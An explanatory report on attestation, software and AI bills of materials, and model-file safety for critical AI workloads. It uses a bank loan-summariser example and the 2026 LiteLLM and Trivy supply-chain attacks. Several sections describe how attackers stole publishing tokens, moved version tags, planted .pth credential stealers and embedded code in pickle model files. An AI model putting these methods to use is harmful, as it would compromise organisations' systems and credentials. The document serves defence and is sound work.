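# Runtime attestation and inventories of models and dependencies for AI systems in critical workloads

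## What are runtime attestation and an AI inventory?

In runtime attestation, a computer sends signed evidence of the software it has loaded to a remote party, who checks the evidence before trusting the computer. An AI inventory is a record of the parts of an AI system, or of the AI models an organisation uses. The inventory describes what should be in the system, and attestation gives evidence of what a particular machine loaded. Banks, hospitals, armed forces and utilities have an interest in both for their critical workloads. A workload is a program or service together with the machines it runs on, and it is critical when its failure would harm patients, customers, public safety or national security.

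Both ideas are older than the current AI industry. Factories kept parts lists a century ago, and PC makers began fitting attestation chips to office computers in the early 2000s. AI systems add unusual parts to the list, above all a very large file of numbers, and organisations often run these systems on hardware they don't own.

### A bank's loan summariser

Suppose a bank wants short summaries of long loan files. It downloads an open-weight language model, whose developer publishes the model file for others to run, and installs it on servers rented from a cloud provider. The servers contain GPUs, the processors that do most of the model's arithmetic. A loan officer uploads a file and reads the two-page summary that the service returns before deciding whether to approve the loan. If the summary leaves out a past default or invents an income, the bank may make a bad loan or turn away a customer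 it should have served.

The service looks like one product to the officer. It has at least these parts:

| Part | What it does | Where the bank gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the trained model | The developer's page on a model-sharing site |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the units the model works on, and turns its output back into text | Usually the same download |
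| Inference server | Loads the weights and answers requests | An open-source project |
| Python packages | Supporting code for the inference server and the bank's own scripts | A public package index |
| GPU driver | Lets the operating system send work to the GPU | The GPU maker, often through the cloud provider |
| Firmware | Low-level code inside the processor, GPU and mainboard | The hardware makers, through the cloud provider |
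| Outside services | Here, a text-recognition service that reads scanned pages | Another company, over the network |

The bank wrote almost none of this. *Roles and Benefits for SBOM Across the Supply Chain* (2019), by a working group in a process that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened, states, "Most software includes other software." Each item in the table is a dependency of the loan summariser, meaning that the service needs it to work. Dependencies also have dependencies. The inference server may need a package that handles web requests, and that package may need an encryption package that nobody at the bank has heard of.

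Some of these parts are harder to keep track of than others. In guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian government's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), notes that AI accelerators add points of attack through their drivers and firmware, which the bank in this example does not choose. The text-recognition service is even harder to track, because the bank never holds a copy of its code to inspect. Engineers can read the model's weights, but these are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal how the model will treat a given loan file.

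### Hashes and signatures

Both practices rely on two pieces of cryptography. One is a hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a 140-gigabyte weights file into 64 characters. It is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. The bank can therefore check whether two enormous files match by comparing their hashes.

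A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key signed some data and that the data has not changed since. The signer creates the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key for checking it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks for such a signature on inventories themselves in its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

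Neither tool shows whether a file is safe. ASD's ACSC warns that a matching hash verifies a file only against its source and doesn't detect changes made before publication. If an attacker tampered with the weights before the developer posted them, the bank's copy will still match the published hash.

### Why the bank needs both

Suppose the bank has a thorough inventory but no attestation. On Monday its engineers test the loan summariser, approve it, and record the version and hash of every file. On Wednesday an intruder with a stolen password replaces the weights on the rented server with an altered copy. The inventory still lists the approved files, so it no longer matches the system that is running.

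Hashing the file on the server again can't reliably show whether the file has changed, because an intruder who controls the server can make the hashing program report the old value. A reliable result has to come from something the intruder does not control, which is why hardware is needed.

The concern extends beyond intruders to the organisation running the system. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note that it is not uncommon for an organisation to claim to run one program while outsiders suspect it of running another. The bank likewise can't be sure that its cloud provider runs the program it claims to run, and the regulator can't be sure that the bank does.

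Now suppose a bank has attestation but no inventory. The server sends a measurement with a genuine signature. A measurement is the hash of a piece of software, taken before the software is used and recorded where software that runs later cannot erase it. The bank cannot interpret the measurement because it never recorded a reference value, which is the measurement that the approved component should produce.

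When a researcher announces a serious flaw in a Python package, a bank needs to know whether its loan summariser contains that package. Even if the bank has kept reference values, it cannot derive a list of components from a hash. Attestation will not reveal the flaw either, because a machine running vulnerable software will still correctly attest to that software.

"Runtime" means that the evidence comes from a machine in operation. It does not imply that the hardware monitors the program continuously. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that the most basic attestation covers only the state of a system at launch, while kernels, drivers and programs continue to load afterwards. If the loan summariser reads its weights from disk ten minutes after start-up, basic evidence may not cover them.

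### Three meanings of "attestation"

Security staff, software engineers and hardware engineers all use the word, for different things.

In procurement, an attestation is usually a supplier's signed statement. The supplier of the inference server might sign a form declaring that it reviews its code and checks third-party components, two practices in the Secure Software Development Framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2022. The attestation lets the bank hold the supplier responsible, but its reliability as evidence depends on how honest the supplier is and how well it knows its own operations.

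Software engineers more often use "attestation" to mean a signed record of how a piece of software was built. The best-known scheme is SLSA, which Google introduced in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now runs. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes SLSA's core as build provenance, which is verifiable data on how a file was produced, who built it and from what inputs. SLSA's levels run from no provenance to build systems hardened against tampering. With such a record, the bank can tell that its copy of the inference server came from the project's public source code and not from an attacker, but the record doesn't show which copy the rented server is currently running.

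Runtime attestation addresses that last question with a signature from hardware. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how reproducibly developers build software for such hardware, firmware in the processor signs a measurement with a key specific to that piece of hardware. A remote verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurement with a trusted reference. The bank no longer has to rely on the cloud provider's word about what is running, but it has to trust the chip maker.

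People use the term "runtime attestation" in more than one sense, even in research. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI inventory with stronger guarantees and describes it as providing "runtime attestation" of code, weights and configuration. Its design signs and versions each component so that someone can later check a deployed system against the signed records. This check is useful, but it differs from a processor signing what it has loaded, so a buyer who sees the term in a product description should ask which kind is on offer.

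### The model inventory and the AI bill of materials

"Inventory" is ambiguous too. A model inventory is a register of the models in use across an organisation, with their owners, purposes and risk ratings. The loan summariser has one line in the bank's register, which might list the head of credit operations as owner, a high risk rating and the date of the last review. The fraud detector and the marketing chatbot have their own lines.

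An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) describes a single system in much finer detail. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of software components and their relationships, to models, datasets and AI infrastructure. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which calls it an "SBOM for AI", published a voluntary list of what it should contain at a minimum in May 2026. The list covers several parts of the loan summariser that an ordinary SBOM could miss, such as the tokenizer type and the interfaces of outside services.

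The bank's board can use the model inventory to find out which lending decisions depend on AI. When a flaw is found in version 2.3 of a package, an engineer can search the AIBOMs for systems that include that version, then look up their owners in the inventory. ASD's ACSC asks organisations to maintain an AIBOM and an SBOM, and separately recommends a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. That registry is narrower than a full model inventory because it need not record who uses a model or for what.

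Opinions differ on whether AI needs its own bill of materials. Safronov and colleagues argue that it does, partly because models keep changing through retraining and partly because different organisations often own the data, train the model and deploy the system. They reject the view that AI is just another category of software, which existing SBOM rules can handle. The retraining argument hardly applies to a bank that downloads one fixed model. A simpler argument is that CISA permits an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. Weights are data, so the bank's SBOM could meet the general baseline without mentioning the model. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need additional elements, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists one that fills this gap, a hash of the weights or model file. The G7 group treats its list as an addition to the ordinary SBOM, which seems right, since most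 of the loan summariser's parts are ordinary software.

### From parts lists to SBOMs

Zhang and colleagues trace bills of materials to the First World War, when engineering drawings listed the components of weapons and their quantities. Car makers relied on structured parts lists in the 1920s and 1930s. In the 1960s IBM built a database system to track the millions of parts in NASA's Apollo spacecraft. The database replaced the flat list with a hierarchy that could handle versions and design changes. For software, NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency* (2018) credits academics with seeing the value of a "software bill of materials" as early as 1995, but the first common format, SPDX, appeared only in 2011. Licensing was a large part of its early purpose. CycloneDX, a format aimed more at security flaws, followed in March 2018.

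That notice opened the US effort. NTIA held its first meeting in July 2018 and brought together software makers and their customers, including the medical device makers and hospitals that ran the first trial. Allan Friedman, who led the work, gave an example in Nextgov's *NTIA to Host Proof-of-Concept Summit in Software Transparency Effort* (2020). The buyer of a large generator gets a list of its parts for planning maintenance, but no such list for the software inside it. Friedman also described a market stalemate in which customers did not ask for the lists and suppliers did not offer them.

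The government partly broke that stalemate in May 2021, when Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity directed the Commerce Department to define what an SBOM must contain. The department published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) that July. It lists seven data fields, including the supplier, component name and version. It describes SBOMs as a foundation for other tools and states that they will not solve every software security problem.

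SBOMs were tested within months, when researchers disclosed a critical flaw in the logging component Log4j in December 2021. Zhang and colleagues report that Log4j was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. NTIA (2022) reported that enterprises with SBOMs quickly found out whether they had the component and where. The claim is plausible, but NTIA gave no figures and was describing the success of its own programme.

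The seven fields required in 2021 did not include a hash. This matters for attestation because a supplier could meet the minimum by naming a component and its version, without recording anything that a machine's measurement could match. CISA added the hash in July 2026, in the text that replaced the 2021 document.

### From the TPM to confidential virtual machines

PC makers developed hardware attestation separately. In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to make personal computers more trustworthy. Its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the work in 2003. They faced the same problem as the bank with its rented server. Security depended on software, and according to the Trusted Computing Group, whichever software ran first controlled the machine. The industry responded with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a dedicated component that holds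 keys and records measurements as the computer starts. It serves as a root of trust, the hardware and keys that a user must trust without further proof.

Many people distrusted the chip. Dave Grawrock, who chaired the group that wrote the specification, recalls in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that companies and governments expected the designers to "do bad things" with it. Free-software activists objected that such hardware protects a computer against its own owner. That is a serious complaint about a home PC, but it is close to what the bank wants when it rents a server, because the cloud provider owns the machine and the bank needs evidence that the provider cannot alter. The chip spread despite the objections, and version 2.0 of the specification came out in 2014 and became an international standard the next year.

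A TPM records what software started, but it does not hide a running program's memory from whoever operates the machine. Processor makers addressed that with trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to it. Intel's SGX, an early design, protects selected regions of one application's memory. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) contrasts this with newer designs, which protect an entire virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Thijsman and colleagues date the shift to protecting whole virtual machines to AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's TDX in 2021. Customers could then move an unmodified operating system and its applications into protected memory.

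The result is a confidential virtual machine. It is designed mainly to protect against the hypervisor, the cloud provider's software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one server and could ordinarily read their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never holds, detects tampering, and signs a measurement of the virtual machine's initial state. A remote verifier can trace that signature back to AMD's certificates. The bank does not need to own special equipment, since Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds rent out machines with SEV-SNP, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026).

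## How have AI systems been compromised through their dependencies and model files?

The guidance from ASD's ACSC and agencies from seven other countries divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. In the bank's loan summariser, the weights and tokenizer count as models, the inference server and Python packages as software, and the text-recognition company as a third-party service. The best-documented attacks of 2026 came through software. Attackers twice put malware into LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. A bank might well use it to connect its programs to the loan summariser.

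LiteLLM is a valuable target because it holds the keys to the services it calls. The first group of attackers, known as TeamPCP, reached it through a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to look for security flaws. Trend Micro describes the attack as part of a campaign across five public software sources that did not specifically target AI.

### The compromise of Trivy

That tool was Trivy, an open-source scanner maintained by Aqua Security. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) traces the compromise to a vulnerable GitHub Action, a reusable step in an automated build. Another security scanner had found the vulnerability months earlier, but nobody had patched it. The attackers used it to steal privileged credentials.

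On 19 March 2026, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, which was available for about three hours, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the GitHub Action that runs Trivy to credential-stealing malware. A tag is a label that a project's owners can move from one copy of the code to another, so for about 12 hours, developers who requested a version of the Action by its tag could get the malware instead. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy, so they still had working credentials three days after the first attack.

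LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish its code. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack* shows from the project's own script that the pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying a checksum. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further weaknesses, that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment and that this environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy only needed to read code, but it could therefore also read the token for publishing to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python users install packages. Dholakia and Jaff believe that the attackers obtained the credentials this way.

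### Two releases on 24 March

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon after. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes from early evidence that they bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub contained no malicious code.

In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the code for LiteLLM's gateway server and ran only when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 added a file called litellm_init.pth. Python executes certain lines in .pth files every time it starts, so this version's malware ran even when a program never used LiteLLM. The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and secrets in environment variables, where programs often keep their keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that did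 not belong to the project.

The malware in LiteLLM was discovered because it had a bug. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware started a new Python process, which ran the .pth file again and started another process, until the machine ran out of memory. A developer named McMahon investigated his frozen computer, found the file and published his findings on the website of the AI company FutureSearch. Without the bug, the compromised releases might have remained available much longer.

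FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the project owner's account closed the public report on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the account. PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined the project, which stopped further installs. By 16:00 UTC, PyPI and LiteLLM's team had deleted both releases.

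### How many organisations were affected?

The available figures measure different things, and some conflict. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives its administrators' figures. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* includes FutureSearch's own estimate of downloads. In August the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced a reconstruction of who had been exposed, and CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* added a figure for the volume of leaked data.

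| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 minutes | LiteLLM | Time from upload to quarantine |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI | Time from upload to quarantine |
| More than 119,000 | PyPI | Downloads of the malicious versions |
| 46,996 | FutureSearch, in CryptoSlate | Estimated downloads over 46 minutes |
| More than 2,500 | CloudSEK | Organisations potentially affected |
| 434,000 | CloudSEK | Build pipelines potentially affected |
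| 153 GB | CPO Magazine | Leaked credentials and other secrets |

The two durations cannot both be right. PyPI's figure is probably the better one, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and gives a time for each step, with the first report arriving 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The difference matters to a bank that installed LiteLLM at noon UTC that day. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC without a fixed version to check.

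The number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of victims. One build pipeline may download the same package many times a day, while a company that keeps its own copy of PyPI may download it once and pass it to hundreds of machines.

CloudSEK's count of pipelines is harder to interpret, because it is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. Installs from companies' own copies of PyPI could explain some of the gap. CloudSEK may also be counting pipelines that never installed LiteLLM but that the attackers could have reached through Trivy or with stolen credentials. CloudSEK describes the 2,500 organisations it counted as "potentially impacted", so that figure is best read as the number of organisations to investigate. None of these figures measures how many credentials were stolen.

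### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It separated its pipeline stages, adopted short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images, the ready-to-run copies of the software that many users install on servers. On 21 October 2026, the new pipeline published another malicious release, version 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM's investigators Jensen and Wang (2026), traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May. A configuration file in one of the company's public repositories contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.

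The attacker used the owner's token to steal tokens from two engineers, then tried to make the release system build from a malicious repository. That change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to turn the restriction off. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to get bug fixes out faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release, so the two stolen engineer tokens were enough. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

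The release appeared at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up for almost another hour while the company woke the people who had access to them. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, which investigators link to the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

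### Would an inventory have helped?

A bank with an inventory could have found out quickly whether it had installed a malicious version, though the inventory would not have blocked either attack. For organisations without an inventory, LiteLLM's report includes scripts, contributed by a user, that search build job logs for the two version numbers.

The question is hard to answer from memory because LiteLLM was often installed as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the compromised versions.

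It is also useful to be able to confirm that software does not include a compromised package. In May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security found malware in more than 170 packages, including version 2.4.6 of the Python package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's developers could tell users that they were safe because LiteLLM's code contacts Mistral's service directly and does not include the package.

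An inventory of production systems would still have missed much of the March attack. A build job can install LiteLLM, run for five minutes and disappear, and a developer's laptop is unlikely to be in the inventory. The inventory also has to record previously installed versions. If a developer installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March and upgraded in April, a list of current installations would show a clean version even though the credentials had been stolen.

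Attackers can still use stolen credentials, such as a database password, after a malicious package is deleted. Datadog Security Labs advises treating all credentials on any machine that installed a malicious version as exposed, and checking for lasting changes and suspicious network traffic.

### Pinned hashes and waiting periods

Pinning a dependency means fixing exactly which copy a build may install. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy, its pipeline would not have picked up the malicious version in March. Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe, and LiteLLM reports that pinning also protected its official Docker image.

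LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute. From the number of malicious downloads, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs took the latest version, which suggests that they were not pinned to a specific version.

Pinning by hash is safer than pinning by version. Pinning a version number was enough to protect LiteLLM users in March, because the attackers published under new version numbers. With Trivy's GitHub Action, the attackers changed what existing version tags pointed to, so pinning to a tag could fail to protect users. BoostSecurity lists Trivy images referenced by hash as unaffected.

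Developers eventually have to update their pins, and anyone who updated LiteLLM while a malicious release was available would have pinned that release and recorded its hash as approved. PyPI therefore also recommends a waiting period, such as refusing any release less than three days old. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and telnyx, a telephone-service package that the same group compromised on 27 March, because they were all blocked within hours.

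Waiting to install new releases also delays urgent security fixes, unless the organisation makes an exception for them. It also depends on somebody else finding the malware first. Security researchers scan new packages on PyPI, so other users aren't the only ones who might find it, but the March attack was discovered because a user's computer froze.

### When the malicious release is official

Many security checks test whether a package is the official one, and the malicious LiteLLM releases in March were published as official ones. PyPI accepts an upload with a valid token and cannot verify who is using it, so the releases appeared on LiteLLM's real page under its real name. The files also matched their hashes on PyPI because the attackers had uploaded them.

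Build provenance had a better chance of exposing the attack, because the attackers skipped LiteLLM's pipeline and could not have produced a genuine record of a build there. PyPI offers such records through Trusted Publishers, which also replaces long-lived tokens with ones that expire quickly. Users can then notice when a release did not come through the project's usual process. LiteLLM adopted the feature only after the attack, so in March a missing record would not have looked unusual to its users.

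This check would probably have missed the malicious release in October too. The company said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the release, so anyone who checked only for LiteLLM's signature would have accepted it. A stricter check might have revealed that the code came from an unfamiliar repository, if the build record included that detail. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no key to steal. This would not prevent another attack like October's, because an attacker who controls the pipeline can still use it to sign anything.

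Comparing a package with its public source code takes more work than checking its signature, but it could expose a malicious package even when the signature is genuine. After the March attack, LiteLLM made this comparison for the releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found that they matched the source.

### Would hardware attestation have helped?

Runtime attestation would probably not have helped most victims much, because the malware could steal credentials from a laptop or a build job long before anyone deployed the package to a server that produces attestation evidence.

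Runtime attestation could have protected some production servers from LiteLLM 1.82.8. If a bank's servers measured their Python packages as well as the operating system, and the bank had reference values for the version it approved, a server with 1.82.8 would produce a different measurement. The bank could then refuse to give that server any passwords or keys. Admission control based on approved hashes could also stop the altered workload from starting. Attestation performed only at launch would miss the change.

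Neither control helps if the bank approves the malicious release. If an engineer had tested version 1.107.0 on the morning of 21 October, seen that it worked and recorded its hash, the malware would have become part of the reference values. The server would then have correctly attested that it was running the approved software. A confidential virtual machine would not have contained the damage, because it keeps out the cloud operator, but the malware would have been running inside it with access to the same secrets as the program it came with.

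### A compromised inventory tool

Developers use Trivy to generate SBOMs as well as to look for flaws, so an attacker who controls it could leave components out of the inventory. The reports on the March attack describe stolen credentials, not falsified SBOMs, but the risk of omissions is a reason to check an inventory against a second tool.

The more immediate problem is that inventories usually omit build tools. Trivy ran during LiteLLM's build but was not part of the finished package, so an ordinary SBOM for LiteLLM would not list it. A bank that searched its SBOMs for Trivy on 20 March, four days before the malicious releases, would have found no connection to LiteLLM. Only LiteLLM's maintainers could have seen the danger, and they would have needed a list of their own build tools.

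An SBOM generator only needs to read files, so it shouldn't have access to publishing credentials. LiteLLM now runs its security scans separately from the step that publishes releases.

### Model files that run code

An attacker can also put malware in the model file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two such models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Each file contained code that connected to the attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the machine that loaded it. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file as unsafe, and Hugging Face removed both within a day of hearing from ReversingLabs. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than a full attack.

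The technique exploits pickle, a file format that Python programs have long used to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. One instruction can look up a function by name, and another can call it with chosen inputs. A normal model file uses these instructions to rebuild its tables of numbers, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Python follows the instructions in order as it reads them. In the Hugging Face case, the malicious instructions came first and the rest of the file was broken, so the attacker's code ran before Python reported an error.

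Other formats contain no instructions for the loading program to run. A safetensors file, for example, contains a short index giving the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without having to call any functions named in the file. To run code through such a file, an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program, which is much harder than writing a malicious pickle.

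Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library that most often loads these pickle files, has reduced the risk by permitting only a limited set of functions by default. Developers can turn the restriction off, and some do to load older models. Some models also come with Python files that the user must run, and these can contain malware even when the weights are in a safe format.

For the loan summariser, the bank could accept only safetensors files, refuse any model that needs its own code, and record the hash of the weights it tested. The format check would stop a malicious pickle even on the first download, when the bank has no earlier hash to compare against. It would not detect hidden behaviour trained into the weights, because that behaviour is stored as ordinary numbers in any format.

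## What does an AI bill of materials record?

An AI bill of materials gives the bank one place to record the hash of the weights it tested and the version and origin of the loan summariser's other parts. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's May 2026 list is a good guide to what else to record, because the cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries agreed on it. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters.

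| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM document: who made it, when and how |
| System | 9 | The whole product, its parts and the data that flows between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, design and training |
| Datasets | 10 | The data for training and testing |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
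| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications and known flaws |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The list is voluntary, and the group may revise it as AI changes. Some countries' laws may already require some of the same information.

### The seven clusters

The metadata cluster describes the AIBOM document, not the AI system. It records the document's author, who may not be the model's producer. If the bank makes an AIBOM for a model it downloaded, the bank is the author and the developer is the producer. Readers should then be careful with any training information in the AIBOM, because the bank did not observe the training.

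For security, the author's signature is probably the most important element in this cluster. Without it, an intruder who replaced the weights could also edit the AIBOM to list the new hash. The generation context is also useful because it records whether the author collected the information before, during or after the build. An AIBOM that describes only the source code can miss later additions, such as those attackers made to LiteLLM in March.

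The system cluster covers the whole product, including its models, databases and other software. Its data-flow element can list the interfaces of outside services. For the loan summariser, this element would show that the bank sends scanned loan files to the text-recognition company. Another element covers how the system uses data, such as whether a service keeps logs or uses customers' data to improve a model.

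In the models cluster, the model identifier is a key for looking up the model in other databases, such as lists of known flaws. A name alone is not enough, because anyone can publish a model under a name that resembles a famous one. The hash identifies the exact file the entry describes, and the hash algorithm element records which method produced the hash so that others can repeat the calculation. If the author cannot get the file, the group asks them to mark the hash as unknown.

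Lineage is the record of which earlier model a model came from. If researchers find hidden malicious behaviour in a popular open-weight model, companies may already have published hundreds of versions with further training, whose file hashes bear no resemblance to the original's. The bank could learn that its model is a descendant only from a record of lineage. The G7 group put lineage inside the model description, next to capabilities and known limitations, instead of giving it its own element, which will make it harder to search with software. The dependency relationship element in the metadata cluster partly makes up for this, because it can record that one component derives from another as well as that one includes another.

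The datasets cluster matters most for poisoning, an attack that plants harmful examples in the training data. Its provenance element covers where the data came from and how people cleaned and labelled it, and its hash shows whether the files have changed since. A sensitivity element flags personal, copyrighted or medical data. The bank can fill in these elements for its own data, but usually not for a downloaded model, because many developers publish little about their training data.

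The two elements of the infrastructure cluster are a list of the firmware, libraries, frameworks and runtime software that the system needs, and a link to a separate bill of materials for the hardware. The security cluster covers the protections in place, any certifications, the producer's security contact page and a link to known vulnerabilities. The performance cluster is the least like a parts list. A result from a test of resistance to manipulation may help a buyer, but an uptime figure does not identify any component and soon goes out of date.

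The group considered adding an element for autonomy, meaning how much an AI system decides without human involvement. This would help a bank judge how much damage a compromise could do, since a hijacked agent with access to payments can move money, while a hijacked summariser can write a misleading summary. The group accepted that autonomy matters for security but did not make it a separate element, because countries may deal with it differently, including through safety rules. The decision is diplomatically reasonable, but it leaves buyers without a standard place to find out how autonomous a system is.

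### The general SBOM underneath

The G7 elements add to the minimum for an ordinary SBOM, which CISA and 17 partner agencies expanded from seven data fields to 17 in July 2026. Three of the new fields describe components, and they are the hash, the hash algorithm and the licence. The other seven describe the document, including the author's signature and the generation context. The G7 list has the same document fields in almost the same words, so a bank that follows both needs to fill them in only once.

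The change in coverage may have the largest practical effect. The 2021 version covered only top-level dependencies, the components a product uses directly, while the 2026 version covers every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. A bank that received a 2021-style SBOM could have missed LiteLLM if it came in through another package. CISA now wants readers to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the faulty component. This standard is demanding because any omission could give false reassurance.

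CISA also now says that when information is missing, authors should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. If a supplier is withholding the origin of a component, for example, the buyer can at least ask why.

The 2026 version replaces "supplier" with "producer", because people disagreed about whether a distributor counted as the supplier. For example, Hugging Face may distribute a model that another company trained. CISA asks for exactly one producer per component, while the G7 group allows several for a model, since one company may do the original training and another the fine-tuning.

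A signature shows that the SBOM is the one the author made, but an author can sign an incomplete list. CISA warns that checking the SBOM's accuracy and completeness takes other methods.

### An entry for the bank's model

Suppose the bank now fine-tunes its language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here 6,000 of its own past loan summaries. It uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the new learning in a small extra file called an adapter. The inference server loads both files. A shortened AIBOM entry, with invented names and values, could look like this:

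```
DOCUMENT
  Subject       loan-summariser-model 2.0
  Author        Example Bank, model engineering team
  Version       1.0, 3 November 2026, 14:20 UTC
  Made          after build, with BOM-Maker 4.1
  Signature     Example Bank release key

BASE MODEL
  Identifier    pkg:huggingface/examplelab/open-70b@7c41d9e
  Producer      Example Lab
  SHA-256       4be1...09d2 (first of 30 files)

ADAPTER
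  Name          loan-summaries-lora 2.0
  Producer      Example Bank
  SHA-256       a97c...51fe
  Depends on    open-70b@7c41d9e
  Trained on    past-summaries-2025

DATASET
  Name          past-summaries-2025
  Contents      6,000 loan files with approved summaries
  Sensitivity   customers' financial records
  SHA-256       1d60...e8a4

INFERENCE SERVER
  Identifier    pkg:pypi/example-server@0.14.2
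  SHA-256       83fb...270c
  Depends on    see separate SBOM

GPU DRIVER
  Version       590.12
  Producer      Example GPU maker
  SHA-256       unknown
```

The document lines come first. The subject is the model the AIBOM describes, and the author is the team that made the list. The version and time let a reader tell this AIBOM from a later correction. "After build" means the team examined the finished files. The tool's name helps if somebody later finds that BOM-Maker 4.1 overlooks certain files. The signature line names the team's signing key.

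The base model's identifier is a package URL, a standard format for recording where a component comes from. It gives the site, the owner, the model's name and, after the @ sign, a commit, which is a code identifying one fixed state of the developer's files. A commit is safer than a movable tag, which attackers can redirect, as they did in the Trivy compromise. The producer line names the company that trained the model. Large models usually come in many files, so a full entry would list all 30 hashes, one for each file.

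The adapter needs its own name, producer and hash because an intruder who swapped it could change every summary without changing the base model's hash. The "depends on" line is needed because the adapter works properly only with the base weights the bank used to train it. The "trained on" line links to the dataset. If the bank instead merged the adapter into the base weights, it would produce new files with new hashes, and the AIBOM would have to state that they derive from open-70b.

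The dataset's name and contents show what the bank trained on. The sensitivity line is also a warning about the adapter, which may hold customers' details because models can memorise parts of their training data. If the bank later suspects poisoning, it can use the dataset's hash to check that it is examining the same data.

The inference server's identifier gives its name and version on PyPI, and the hash identifies the exact file the bank installed. The last line points to a separate SBOM that lists the server's own dependencies. CISA allows dependencies to be listed separately if the reader can get that SBOM.

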